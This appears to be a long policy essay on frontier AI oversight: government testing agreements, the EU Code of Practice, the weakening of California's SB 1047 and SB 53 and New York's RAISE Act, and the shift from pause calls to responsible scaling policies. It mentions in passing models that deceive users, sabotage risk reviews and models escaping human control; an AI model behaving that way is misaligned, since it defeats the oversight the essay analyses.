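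The 2026 terms are much more substantial than the promises of 2023. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with reduced or removed safeguards. These versions are useful because evaluators learn little about a model's knowledge of pathogens when it refuses every question about them, and a thief or a clever user may get past the refusals. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, where evaluators can use information about weapons that they couldn't share with a company.

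Government testing avoids one of the problems Raji and colleagues identified, because the developer neither selects nor pays the individual testers. But the testers still depend on the developer for access. The terms NIST announced provide for sharing information and a clear understanding of AI capabilities within government, but include no commitment to publish results. If a test finds problems, the expected response is "voluntary product improvements".

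The June 2026 executive order made the consequences of a bad test result less clear. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, expected assessments under the order to build on CAISI's evaluations. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* reports that the order called for a classified benchmark of hacking ability to determine which models it covers. Wang's *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (2026) reports that the White House withheld its August framework, including the test metrics and start date. By then, officials had shown with GPT-5.6 that they could get a company to limit a release. A bad result might therefore delay a model, but no public rule specifies when, and the testing agreements don't give officials the power to delay it.

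Britain's institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, has obtained similarly deep access. It reports that Anthropic and OpenAI gave it non-public tools and details of their safeguards. It also has a research agreement with Google DeepMind, announced in *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*, that covers shared data, joint publications and work on monitoring models' written reasoning. The agreement is part of a wider memorandum between the UK government and the company, which also gives British scientists priority access to DeepMind's scientific models. Raji and colleagues cite evidence that financial auditors who hope to sell a client other services produce lower-quality audits. The comparison is loose, since the institute sells nothing, but a government that receives valuable favors from a company has more to lose by publishing a harsh report on it.

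Most outside testers have less access than the two institutes. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most could only send prompts to a model and read the answers. Some companies used outside evaluators without naming them in their published reports. Tests were one-off, and companies often updated their systems without letting outsiders reassess the risks. Testers focused on what models could do and paid relatively little attention to how companies managed risk, so the part of an audit that depends on records and interviews was mostly missing.

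Brundage and colleagues also propose four levels of assurance. They put the best current practice, such as METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, at the lowest level. They want the leading developers to reach the next level soon, which would require auditors to use more non-public information and rely less on the company's word. The two highest levels aren't yet feasible. At the highest, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company.

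On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a four-point accord at the White House that includes independent audits and stronger internal controls. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) describe its commitments as voluntary in *AISN #83*, the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, saw the accord as a sign that the United States would stick to self-regulation. Londono (2026) welcomed that approach in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, but noted that it left other questions unanswered. The accord is closer than the 2023 commitments to what researchers had proposed, because it refers to audits as well as testing. But because the obligation is only moral, the public has no remedy if a signatory hires a friendly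 auditor or none at all.

### The European middle case

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce *systemic risks*, meaning large-scale harms that could spread across society. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out one way to comply. The European Commission calls the code a voluntary tool in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, but a developer that doesn't sign it must still satisfy the Act. A signatory's promise of outside evaluation is therefore backed by binding law, unlike the American commitments.

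Independent experts wrote the code in several drafts. Under the first, from November 2024, signatories would ensure "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" of models with systemic risk, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. The testers could include the EU's AI Office as well as outside evaluators. "Sufficient" is vague, but the first draft did call for outside testing of these models.

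During the drafting, industry lobbyists objected to giving evaluators generous time, computing budgets and largely unrestricted access, which they said went far beyond the existing practice of admitting selected assessors under strict conditions. By the third draft, in March 2025, the requirement exempted models that could be deemed sufficiently safe. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) also left out key performance indicators, which could have given evaluators something definite to check, and advised readers not to expect them in the final version.

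The final code was published in July 2025. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy group, it requires signatories to use qualified independent evaluators unless the model is "already proven comparably safe" or they have made "reasonable efforts" to find evaluators and failed.

The exception for comparable models is fairly easy to defend. Suppose a developer releases a cheaper version of a model that has already gone through the full process. If the new version is similar in design and scores no higher on the relevant benchmarks, another outside evaluation might add little. A model more capable than any before it should not qualify, so the exception mostly covers routine releases. It could still exempt a model that needs testing, since two models with the same scores may differ in how readily they deceive their users.

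The exception for a shortage of evaluators is more worrying, because the developer partly controls whether there is a shortage. If it offers only a few days for the work, low pay and a strict confidentiality agreement, good evaluators may refuse. The AI Office would then have to decide whether the developer had made reasonable efforts to find one.

When outside evaluation does happen, the final code requires that evaluators get adequate access, for example to the model's internal activity, its written reasoning and the versions with the fewest safeguards. The access requirements became more specific during drafting, but the evaluation itself became easier to avoid. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains that developers should publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only when this is needed to reduce risk, and not for models that qualify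 as "similarly safe or safer". An evaluator cannot veto a release, although the Act separately lets the Commission require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model.

| | Who picks the tester? | What access? | Are results published? | Can a bad result stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit as proposed | Preferably a regulator or oversight board | Models, records and staff | At least in summary | Yes, in the 2023 proposals |
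| White House commitments, 2023 | The developer | Whatever the developer allows | The developer reports flaws and risks | Only if the developer decides |
| Bletchley statement, 2023 | Not settled | Not settled | Governments may share them with each other | No |
| US and UK institute agreements | The institute, once the developer agrees to testing | Unreleased models, often with safeguards removed | Some, with no general duty | Not under the agreements |
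| EU code, 2025 | The developer, from qualified evaluators | Model internals and less guarded versions | Summaries, where needed to reduce risk | Not by the evaluator; the Commission can intervene |

### Were mandatory audits premature?

The argument that audits were premature begins with the admission in 2020 that nobody yet had established methods for auditing AI. Six years later, Brundage and colleagues still found no criteria that were both universally accepted and sufficiently detailed. Most existing laws require a developer to have some kind of safety policy but set few requirements for its quality, so an auditor would often have only the company's own policy to audit against.

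Vague standards produce bad audits even in familiar fields. Raji and colleagues cite a study in which food safety inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the health code. AI auditors have no standard as settled as a health code. Premature AI audits could also give false reassurance about a dangerous model, just as companies can already get their environmental and social records certified against criteria so loose that the certificate means very little.

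Auditors are also scarce, because few organizations combine the expertise in machine learning, security, biology and corporate governance that the work requires. Audit firms are small compared with the developers, so a single lawsuit over an unfavorable report could ruin one. Brundage and colleagues worry that auditors will therefore turn down the riskiest systems, and that requiring more audits than the field can supply will encourage corner-cutting.

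Supporters of a mandate reply that standards and auditors appear once the law creates a demand for them. The United States began requiring some aircraft certification in 1926, with the support of industry leaders who thought federal standards would help them sell air travel. It tightened the standards considerably after a crash over the Grand Canyon in 1956. In finance, the collapse of Enron led Congress to set up a board to oversee the auditors of public companies. Research that Raji and colleagues cite found that the board's inspections raised the quality of audits by pushing weaker firms out of the market. The finance example supports only part of the reply, because the United States already had a large accounting profession when Congress created the board, and AI has no equivalent profession.

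The years of voluntary testing produced capable government testers, a few specialist organizations and some early standards, so the field did grow without a mandate. But participation remained concentrated among a few developers, and the least careful developers have the strongest reason to stay out. Customers can put pressure on a company that sells to banks and hospitals, but not on Safe Superintelligence, which Brundage and colleagues mention as a developer that doesn't prioritize selling its models. Companies that agree to voluntary audits also bear costs that their competitors avoid.

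The shortage of standards and auditors was a good reason not to require full audits in 2020, but it is a weaker reason to keep them voluntary in 2026, because a law can start with the parts that auditors already know how to do. For example, auditors can check whether a company ran the tests it says it ran without an agreed measure of how dangerous a model is. A legislature could require that check first, set the start date a few years ahead so that auditors can train, and add harder requirements as methods improve. A company could pass this check easily by promising very little, so the law also needs a minimum standard for the promises. Illinois has passed a law requiring audits from 2028, after legislators elsewhere dropped audit clauses from their bills. As a gentler step, Brundage and colleagues suggest that government agencies buy AI for sensitive uses, such as health and defense, only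 from audited developers.

Lawmakers who mandate audits must also decide what happens when a developer can't find an auditor. The EU code excuses the developer, which weakens the developer's incentive to help increase the supply of auditors. A stricter law would delay the model's release until an auditor was available. Developers would then have a strong reason to pay for auditors' training and offer them decent terms, but a handful of busy audit firms could delay the whole industry.

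## What was taken out of the California and New York bills?

Along with the audit clauses, legislators in California and New York dropped a ban on developers releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 contained the ban, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill after California's legislature passed it in 2024. Wiener's narrower SB 53, which became law in 2025, does not include the ban. In New York, the first version of Assemblymember Alex Bores's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act also contained it. The act passed in June 2025, and its final version, completed in March 2026, omits the ban.

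### SB 1047 at full strength

SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million worth of computing. In June 2024, the compute threshold was about ten times what had been used to train any existing model, so at first the bill would have applied to no one. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which strengthened the bill that month, listed a developer's duties in the order they would arise.

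Before training, the developer had to secure the model against theft, build the ability to shut it down and write a safety protocol. The protocol had to give "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model with an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling critical harm, such as mass casualties or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. Before release, the developer had to assess the model and add safeguards. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model or use it commercially. From 2028 it would also need a certificate of compliance from a state-accredited auditor, which was the closest either state came to requiring a license.

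A new Frontier Model Division would accredit the auditors, review developers' annual certifications and adjust the computing threshold. Developers had 72 hours to report a safety incident. Operators of large computing clusters had to identify any customer buying enough computing power to train a covered model. For violations, the attorney general could seek up to 10% of the cost of developing the model, excluding labor, and up to 30% for a repeat. For the cheapest covered model, the maximum fines would have been about

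0.10 × $100 million = $10 million, then 0.30 × $100 million = $30 million.

The maximum rose with the size of the model. A developer that spent $1 billion could have owed $100 million for a first violation.

### Anthropic's letter and the August amendments

On July 23, 2024, Anthropic (2024) told the Assembly that it would support the bill only if Wiener amended it. It argued mainly that nobody yet knew enough about AI safety to write good standards. Its own leaders had spent months drafting a safety framework, and first applying it to a product launch had exposed many ambiguities. Anthropic argued that a state agency that had never built a frontier model would probably do worse and might lock the industry into poor practices.

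The company proposed deterrence instead. The state would require developers to publish a safety plan but would not prescribe its contents. Before any harm occurred, the state could punish a developer only for failing to publish or implement the plan, making false statements about it, or creating an imminent danger of catastrophe. If a defective plan contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share the liability.

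Anthropic had an obvious interest in lighter rules, but researchers who wanted compulsory audits also admitted that the methods were immature. The argument is weaker where it relies on liability. A company can't pay for a pandemic, so the threat of damages stops growing once the harm exceeds what the company is worth. Liability also does nothing for the victims of the first disaster, whereas an inspection might have prevented it.

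Wiener accepted many of the requests on August 15. Calvin explained each change in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, writing on behalf of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. The table compares Anthropic's main requests with the amended bill and with SB 53 a year later.

| Anthropic's request, July 2024 | SB 1047 after August 2024 | SB 53 as passed in 2025 |
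|---|---|---|
| No new agency | Division abolished, but a nine-member board remains | No new regulator |
| Little enforcement before harm | Fines only for harm or imminent risk, though a court order can come earlier | Fines for failing to publish, report or follow the framework |
| The quality of a safety plan counts in deciding liability | Granted | No liability clause |
| 15 days to report incidents, not 72 hours | Refused | 15 days |
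| No whistleblower duties for contractors | Duties eased | Contractors excluded |
| No customer checks by cloud providers | Refused | No customer checks |

Several requests that Wiener refused in 2024 were part of the 2025 law. This doesn't prove that Anthropic was responsible, since trade associations were pushing for similar changes.

Some of the August changes are easy to defend. The amended bill required developers to specify their tests before release instead of before training began. Anthropic had pointed out that a training run can last months and that nobody can list every test in advance. The bill also stopped requiring certifications under penalty of perjury, after critics claimed that developers could go to prison for an honest mistake. Existing law on giving false documents to a public agency still applied, so the public lost little.

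The change from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" is more mixed. Courts have centuries of experience with reasonable care, which requires a developer to act as a sensible person would in its position. The think tank Brookings expected the change to bring less rigorous safety but more legal certainty.

Limiting fines to cases of harm or imminent risk significantly weakened the bill. Under the amended version, a developer that skipped its tests and released a model that hurt nobody might have paid no fine, even though the bill was meant to prevent developers from skipping tests. The attorney general could still ask a court for an order, but the bill no longer listed shutting down or deleting the model as remedies.

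Wiener's August amendments also strengthened parts of the bill. Developers would have to publish their protocols and audit reports, with redactions, instead of only sending them to the state. The state's rules for auditors became binding, and auditors who knowingly misrepresented their findings could face penalties.

### Newsom's veto

The amendments partly persuaded Anthropic, which wrote to Newsom on August 21 that the bill was now halfway between the original and the company's own version (Anthropic, 2024). It said the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but was not certain, and it still worried about the audit rules and about court orders issued before any harm occurred. Wiener said the changes answered many of the industry's concerns (Fortune, 2024).

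Other opponents did not change their position. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm, had told Wiener that the bill would hinder innovation and investment and weaken the country's technological lead. The House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged the amendments in a letter of August 19 but still saw substantial problems in the bill's basic design. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked Newsom to veto the bill.

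Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill on September 29, mainly because it used cost and computing power to decide which models to regulate. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, so regulating only the largest could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored where a model was used and applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system. He wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems could do.

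The objection about small models supports a wider law or a better threshold, but it gives no reason to weaken the duties of the largest developers. The point about where a model is used makes sense for software that screens job applicants or approves loans. It makes less sense for catastrophic risks, because a model that can guide someone through making a pathogen is dangerous whether a hospital or a games company deploys it.

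Newsom did not specifically criticize the audits, the shutdown requirement or the ban on unsafe releases. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe, and he wanted consequences for bad actors to be "clear and enforceable". His veto message therefore offers little justification for most of the cuts legislators later made, although it made any bill resembling SB 1047 politically risky.

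### What SB 53 gained in July 2025

After the veto, Newsom convened a working group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley. Its June 2025 report recommended transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and third-party evaluation. The report drew heavily on the history of other industries. Tobacco companies had concealed what they knew about lung cancer, which the group took as a reason to require disclosure. Energy companies had run simulations that predicted serious harm, and the group thought independent assessment could have helped policymakers act on the results.

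Wiener rewrote SB 53 to follow the report. The bill dropped SB 1047's release ban and required developers to publish a safety protocol and a report on each new model. On July 16, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) announced further amendments, which Wiener had accepted. Most strengthened the bill. Developers would have to disclose the thresholds at which they considered a model dangerous, tell the attorney general when a model first crossed one, and report an imminent threat to life within 24 hours.

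The largest addition was an annual independent audit, starting in 2030. The auditor would check whether the developer had substantially followed its own protocol, and whether the protocol was clear enough to judge compliance. The auditor would see all the relevant material and send a summary to the attorney general. The committee compared self-assessment to letting students grade their own exams. Commenters on the working group's draft had objected that there were too few qualified auditors, so the committee chose 2030 to give the market four years to grow.

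The California committee also cited New York's RAISE Act, which it believed required audits, but its footnote linked to an earlier version of the bill. New York's legislators had already removed the audit clause before they passed the act in June.

To spare startups, the committee amended the bill in July to exempt developers with annual revenue of $100 million or less. It took that figure from Anthropic's proposal for a transparency law.

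### What SB 53 lost in September

Wiener amended the bill again on September 5, a week before the end of the session. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed more than a dozen changes and said they were all meant "to address opposition concerns". It didn't say which opponent asked for which change or what evidence they gave.

The final bill omitted the audit requirement. This cut is the hardest to defend, because the 2030 start date had already addressed the main objection to audits, and the auditor would only have checked whether a company kept its promises. Anthropic still praised the final bill for applying the working group's principle of "trust but verify" through disclosure. In July, the committee had used the same principle to argue that disclosure without audits was not enough.

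SB 53 also lost the requirement that developers disclose whether they could shut down their models, which was all that remained of SB 1047's shutdown requirement. The September text requires developers only to describe how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, which they could do without discussing shutdown.

Wiener also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. Few startups would have needed the higher limit, because training a model with 10^26 operations costs hundreds of millions of dollars, by Wiener's own description. The case for an exemption is that small companies can't afford a compliance department, but a company spending that much can. A laboratory with rich investors and few customers, such as Safe Superintelligence, could train a very powerful model and stay below the limit. Developers under the limit must still report incidents, but their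 reports on new models need to include only basic facts such as the release date, the languages supported and the intended uses.

Even the trade associations criticized this approach. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association argued that the law should cover risky models whatever the company's size, and gave the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example. The working group had also cautioned against thresholds based on the developer. Newsom's complaint about SB 1047, that small developers might build dangerous models, applies more strongly to SB 53, which he signed, because it kept the computing threshold and added a revenue test. The July text would have let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer, but in September Wiener replaced this with annual recommendations from the Department of Technology, which the legislature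 can ignore.

The whistleblower protections in SB 53 also shrank. In 2024 Anthropic had warned that covering every contractor might include data labelers and food vendors. That objection no longer applied by July 2025, when SB 53 covered only contractors and advisers who worked on catastrophic risk. The September text dropped them too and protects only employees whose jobs involve the risk of critical safety incidents. An outside tester who finds that a company is lying about its safety results therefore has no protection under the act. The trade associations said California's general whistleblower laws were sufficient, but the working group had already explained that those laws leave a gap, because a company that breaks its own safety policy may not be breaking any law.

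The definition of an incident also changed, which attracted less attention. The July text required a developer to report any theft of its model's weights, but the final text requires a report only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury as a result. A report is most useful before anyone uses the stolen model, and the new definition doesn't require one at that stage. There is, however, a reasonable case for excluding trivial breaches, such as an employee opening a file without permission. The final text also dropped the duty to report when a model first crosses a danger threshold.

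Developers also have to publish less. The July version required them to describe their safety procedures "in specific detail", explain why they had decided to release each model, and disclose how much access outside testers got and what the testers were forbidden to reveal. The final version requires them to describe their general approach and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, which may not include details such as whether testers had three days.

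The final text replaced public risk assessments of models that a company uses only internally with confidential summaries for the state's Office of Emergency Services. This change is easier to defend, because details about an unreleased model's weaknesses could help attackers, and the working group had advised caution in disclosing specific vulnerabilities. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule, so the state may still learn about a danger before the model is released. However, the July text already allowed companies to redact anything that threatened security.

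The final law lowered the maximum fine only for repeated serious offenses. The committee described the change as a reduction from $10 million to $1 million, but the July bill reserved the higher figure for a developer that knowingly created a serious danger for a second time. A first offense of that kind carried a fine of up to $1 million. A harmless violation, such as a late report, carried at most $10,000, and the company could avoid the fine by correcting the mistake within 30 days. The final law has a single cap of $1 million per violation, with the amount depending on severity. This raised the maximum for minor violations, and the trade associations complained about a possible $1 million fine for a paperwork error.

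For a developer that spent $1 billion on a model, the maximum fine for a first violation fell from $100 million in SB 1047 to $1 million in SB 53. For the smallest company subject to SB 53's full duties, $1 million is about 0.2% of a year's revenue. But California can impose this fine before anyone is hurt, which the amended SB 1047 would seldom have allowed.

### How California's text replaced New York's

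The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 no longer required audits but kept the bill's central prohibition. According to Willkie's *New York State Senate passes RAISE Act to establish reporting requirements* (2025), large developers could not deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. They also had to put safeguards in place and review their safety protocols every year.

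The act also covered some smaller models made by distillation, in which developers train a small model on the output of a large one to get similar abilities at a much lower cost. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the act applied to models distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost exceeded $5 million. This partly addressed Newsom's objection that the most expensive models aren't the only dangerous ones.

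Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to replace the bill's entire text with California's law or veto it, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Bores negotiated a compromise that used much of the California text but kept several of the original provisions. Hochul signed the original bill in December on the understanding that legislators would amend it, a common practice in New York, and signed the amendment on March 27, 2026.

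Governor Hochul's stated reason was that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). This is a fair criticism of a phrase like "unreasonable risk", which a company can't easily apply to a model whose abilities nobody fully understands. But legislators could have kept the prohibition, which most needed clarifying rules, and asked a regulator to define the phrase. The same amendment that removed the prohibition created a regulator with the power to write rules.

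New York copied much of its amended RAISE Act from California's SB 53. The two states now require identical frameworks and transparency reports and use the same definition of catastrophic risk (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). The New York State Senate text repeats SB 53's list of reportable incidents word for word, including the rule that a theft of weights counts only if it leads to death or injury. It also adopts, with a few words changed, SB 53's legislative finding that collective safety will depend partly on developers taking due care. The original RAISE Act would have made failing to take such care illegal in the most serious cases.

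Matching laws let a developer write one framework for both states, which saves legal costs that could go to safety work. But New York could have had most of that benefit by adopting California's forms and definitions while keeping its own ban on dangerous releases, because a company can file the same document in both states and still obey an additional prohibition in one of them.

New York's maximum fines fell by 90%. The original act allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. SB 1047 would have allowed the same amounts for a $100 million model. New York's final figures are $1 million and $3 million, according to BillTrack50, a legislative tracking service. The main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue (PYMNTS's *New York Joins California in Setting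 AI Regulation Benchmarks* (2026)). The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

Bores kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls a marked departure from California's 15 days. Anthropic had argued in 2024 that so short a deadline would distract the people responding to an incident. A company can send a few sentences first and add the rest later, which weakens that objection. California also requires a report within 24 hours when lives are in imminent danger, which narrows the difference between the states.

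New York also gained a new office in the Department of Financial Services that will oversee the law, write rules and collect fees from developers to pay for its work. California has no such office, and SB 53 sends its reports to an emergency agency with many other jobs. An office with its own budget is more likely to read the frameworks closely and notice when a company isn't following one. In May 2026 a New York state senator introduced a separate bill on third-party verification, *S 10373*, which went to the Senate's technology committee (FastDemocracy, 2026).

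The table compares the successive versions on the six features of dilution.

| Version | What binds developers? | What triggers the duties? | Who verifies? | Maximum fine | Whom does it cover? | When does it start? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, June 2024 | Ban on unreasonably risky releases; "reasonable assurance" | Training, release, incidents | State-accredited auditor | 10% of development cost, then 30% | Models over 10^26 operations and $100 million | 2025; audits from 2028 |
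| SB 1047, August 2024 | Same ban; "reasonable care" | Same, but tests specified before release | Auditor under binding state rules | 10% of computing cost, then 30%, for harm or imminent risk | Same, with a $10 million minimum for modified models | 2025; audits later |
| RAISE, June 2025 | Ban on unreasonably risky releases | Release, incidents | The developer, yearly | $10 million, then $30 million | As SB 1047, plus distilled models over $5 million | Soon after signing |
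| SB 53, July 2025 | Duty to publish and implement its own protocol | Release, incidents, crossing a danger threshold | Independent auditor | $1 million, then $10 million, for the worst violations | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million revenue | 2026; audits from 2030 |
| SB 53, final | Duty to publish and follow its own framework | Release, fewer kinds of incident | State agencies, mainly from company reports | $1 million | Full duties above $500 million revenue | 2026 |
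| RAISE, final | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53, with a 72-hour deadline | New state office | $1 million, then $3 million | Full duties above $500 million revenue | 2027 |

### What the concessions bought

The concessions did not win over most of the industry. After the September amendments, Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group still opposed SB 53. The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies also still opposed it unless Wiener allowed 60 days to correct violations, added more protection for trade secrets and dropped the special whistleblower rules. The committee cautioned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions, since the new text was only days old.

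Among developers, Anthropic's support grew most clearly, from cautious approval of SB 1047 to a public endorsement of SB 53 on September 8 (Anthropic (2025)). In its letter to the legislature, the company argued that competition might otherwise tempt developers to cut back their voluntary safety and disclosure programs. Making those programs legal duties would remove some of the temptation. This is probably the best argument for the final law, which holds a company to its promises but lets the company decide how much to promise. Anthropic had warned Newsom about this problem in August 2024, saying that if the law required only transparency, companies could declare very weak safety practices and face little more than public disapproval. The remedy it favored then was liability for catastrophes, which SB 53 doesn't include.

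The concessions mattered more to the governors. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which included audits and a release ban, and signed SB 53, which had neither. Hochul would not accept the RAISE Act without much of California's language. Wiener and Bores had the votes to pass stronger laws easily, but the governors could block them. The California Senate approved SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1 and an early version of SB 53 by 37 to 0.

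## How did calls for a pause become conditional company policies?

The release bans that legislators removed in California and New York would have stopped one dangerous model at a time. An open letter in March 2023 had gone much further, calling on every AI lab to stop training its most powerful models for six months. No leading developer agreed. That September, Anthropic made a narrower promise to stop if its own models became too dangerous for its safeguards. Other developers made similar promises, but in February 2026 Anthropic dropped most of its own. By November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted a law to slow the whole industry, though he still opposed a pause.

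### The letter of March 2023

The Future of Life Institute published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* on March 22, 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the businessman Elon Musk. They called on all labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and they wanted governments to impose one if the labs didn't act quickly. Labs and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, which outsiders would audit.

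The demand was strong in that it applied to everyone at once, but its triggers were vague. There was no agreed measure of whether a model was more powerful than GPT-4, and the letter set no test for when training could resume. The leading labs carried on, and Musk founded a competitor, xAI, the same year.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) still thought the request had made little sense. He argued that the labs of 2023 would not have known what to do with the time, because their models couldn't act coherently on their own or deceive anyone very well. He compared studying those models to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. This is a decent objection to a pause for technical research, but the signatories also wanted time to write rules, which didn't require more capable models to study. Some supporters also valued a first pause mainly because it would make later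 ones easier.

### A pause with conditions

ARC Evals, the evaluator that later became METR, proposed that developers decide in advance when they would stop. It called such a plan a *responsible scaling policy*, or RSP. "Scaling" is the industry's word for training ever larger models. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, helped to develop the idea. Anthropic adopted the first RSP on September 19, 2023. A policy of this kind works in four steps:

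1. The developer names a capability threshold, such as a model's ability to help a novice make a biological weapon.
2. It decides which safeguards a model with that ability would need, for example filters that block dangerous requests and security that keeps thieves away from the weights.
3. It tests its models at set intervals to see how close they are to the threshold.
4. If a model gets there before the safeguards are ready, the developer stops training or releasing it until they are.

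Anthropic grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modeled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle pathogens. It placed its 2023 models at ASL-2 and described ASL-3 in some detail, but left the higher levels largely undefined. Anthropic planned to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms). To leave a safety margin, it would set the tests to raise an alarm when a model still needed about six times more effective compute to reach the threshold. A model that narrowly passed one test could therefore grow fourfold before the next and still be below the threshold.

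An RSP called for a halt only under certain conditions, which might never be met, rather than immediately. It covered only the developer that wrote it, and that developer did most of the testing. But it addressed what should trigger a halt and what should end it, which the letter had left open.

From the start, ARC Evals allowed developers to write an exception into their policies, under which they could continue past their limits if reckless competitors were pressing ahead. A developer using the exception would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was doing so and that its scaling was no longer safe. Anthropic's first exception was narrower. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, for the research organization GovAI, that it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help to prevent.

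### The argument of October 2023

Supporters and critics of RSPs argued it out in a series of posts in October, shortly before the Bletchley summit. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic who had helped to draft its policy, gave the most confident defense in *RSPs are pauses done right*. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Anyone who wants a pause, and not a permanent ban, must have some condition in mind for ending it.
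2. A developer can write that condition into its policy, by promising to stop at a certain capability and resume only after showing a certain kind of safety.
3. Companies will accept such a promise more readily than an immediate halt, because their current models are not yet dangerous enough to trigger it.
4. Governments will see the policies working and turn them into binding rules for everyone.
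5. By the time models might be able to escape human control, developers will either understand them well enough to prove them safe or have to stop by law.

The first premise is slightly oversimplified, since a person can reasonably think that AI is moving too fast without knowing what evidence would reassure them. The fourth matters most because, if governments don't act, the stop applies only to developers that volunteer, and only while they continue to. Hubinger acknowledged that his argument needed government regulation, and in 2026 he thought it extremely unlikely that RSPs would become that regulation.

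Paul Christiano, who ran the Alignment Research Center, the parent organization of ARC Evals, gave more qualified support. He thought good policies could reduce the risk dramatically and that even Anthropic's first policy made a pause more likely if safeguards fell behind. He thought a lasting global pause that also covered computer hardware would reduce the risk further, but would be so hard to achieve that it shouldn't be the only option. He expected RSPs to make effective regulation more likely, and said he would have significant reservations about them if he thought they made it less likely.

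Karnofsky's post, *We're Not Ready*, started from a gloomier view. He would have paused AI development if the decision had been his alone, but he saw RSPs as a good compromise with people who thought the danger was distant or doubtful. Such people have no reason to accept a pause today, but they can accept one that depends on evidence they don't expect to see. Karnofsky predicted that this broader agreement would make it easier to get well-designed, well-enforced regulation. His marriage to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, gave him a financial interest in the company.

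Simeon Campos, the head of the French safety organization SaferAI, disagreed with all three in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*. In established industries, he argued, risk management starts by setting a tolerable level of risk, stated as a probability and a severity, and then determines the safeguards needed to stay within it. Anthropic's policy started from capabilities and never gave a tolerable probability of disaster. Its terms were also loose enough that the company could decide for itself whether it had complied. Campos also objected to the name, which implied that companies could keep scaling and were doing so responsibly. He expected RSPs to do harm by default, since policymakers might mistake them for adequate risk management.

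Other critics wanted instead to tell governments that progress was already too fast and ask for limits on the computing power used in training, which need no elaborate tests. Nobody in the debate thought that voluntary policies were enough, but people disagreed about whether such policies would lead governments to go further or make them feel that they could wait. Governments later wrote safety frameworks into law, mostly without a duty to stop. This was less than Hubinger predicted, but more than would have happened if the policies had only reassured governments.

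### The Seoul commitments and the rival clauses

Written promises to pause under certain conditions spread quickly. On May 21, 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to set thresholds beyond which it would consider a risk intolerable. In the extreme case, a company would not develop or deploy a model at all if it couldn't keep the risk below its thresholds.

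This remains the industry's widest agreement on stopping. But each company set its own thresholds, and no authority could punish a company for ignoring them. By early 2026, Williams and Freund had counted 11 companies besides Anthropic with similar frameworks.

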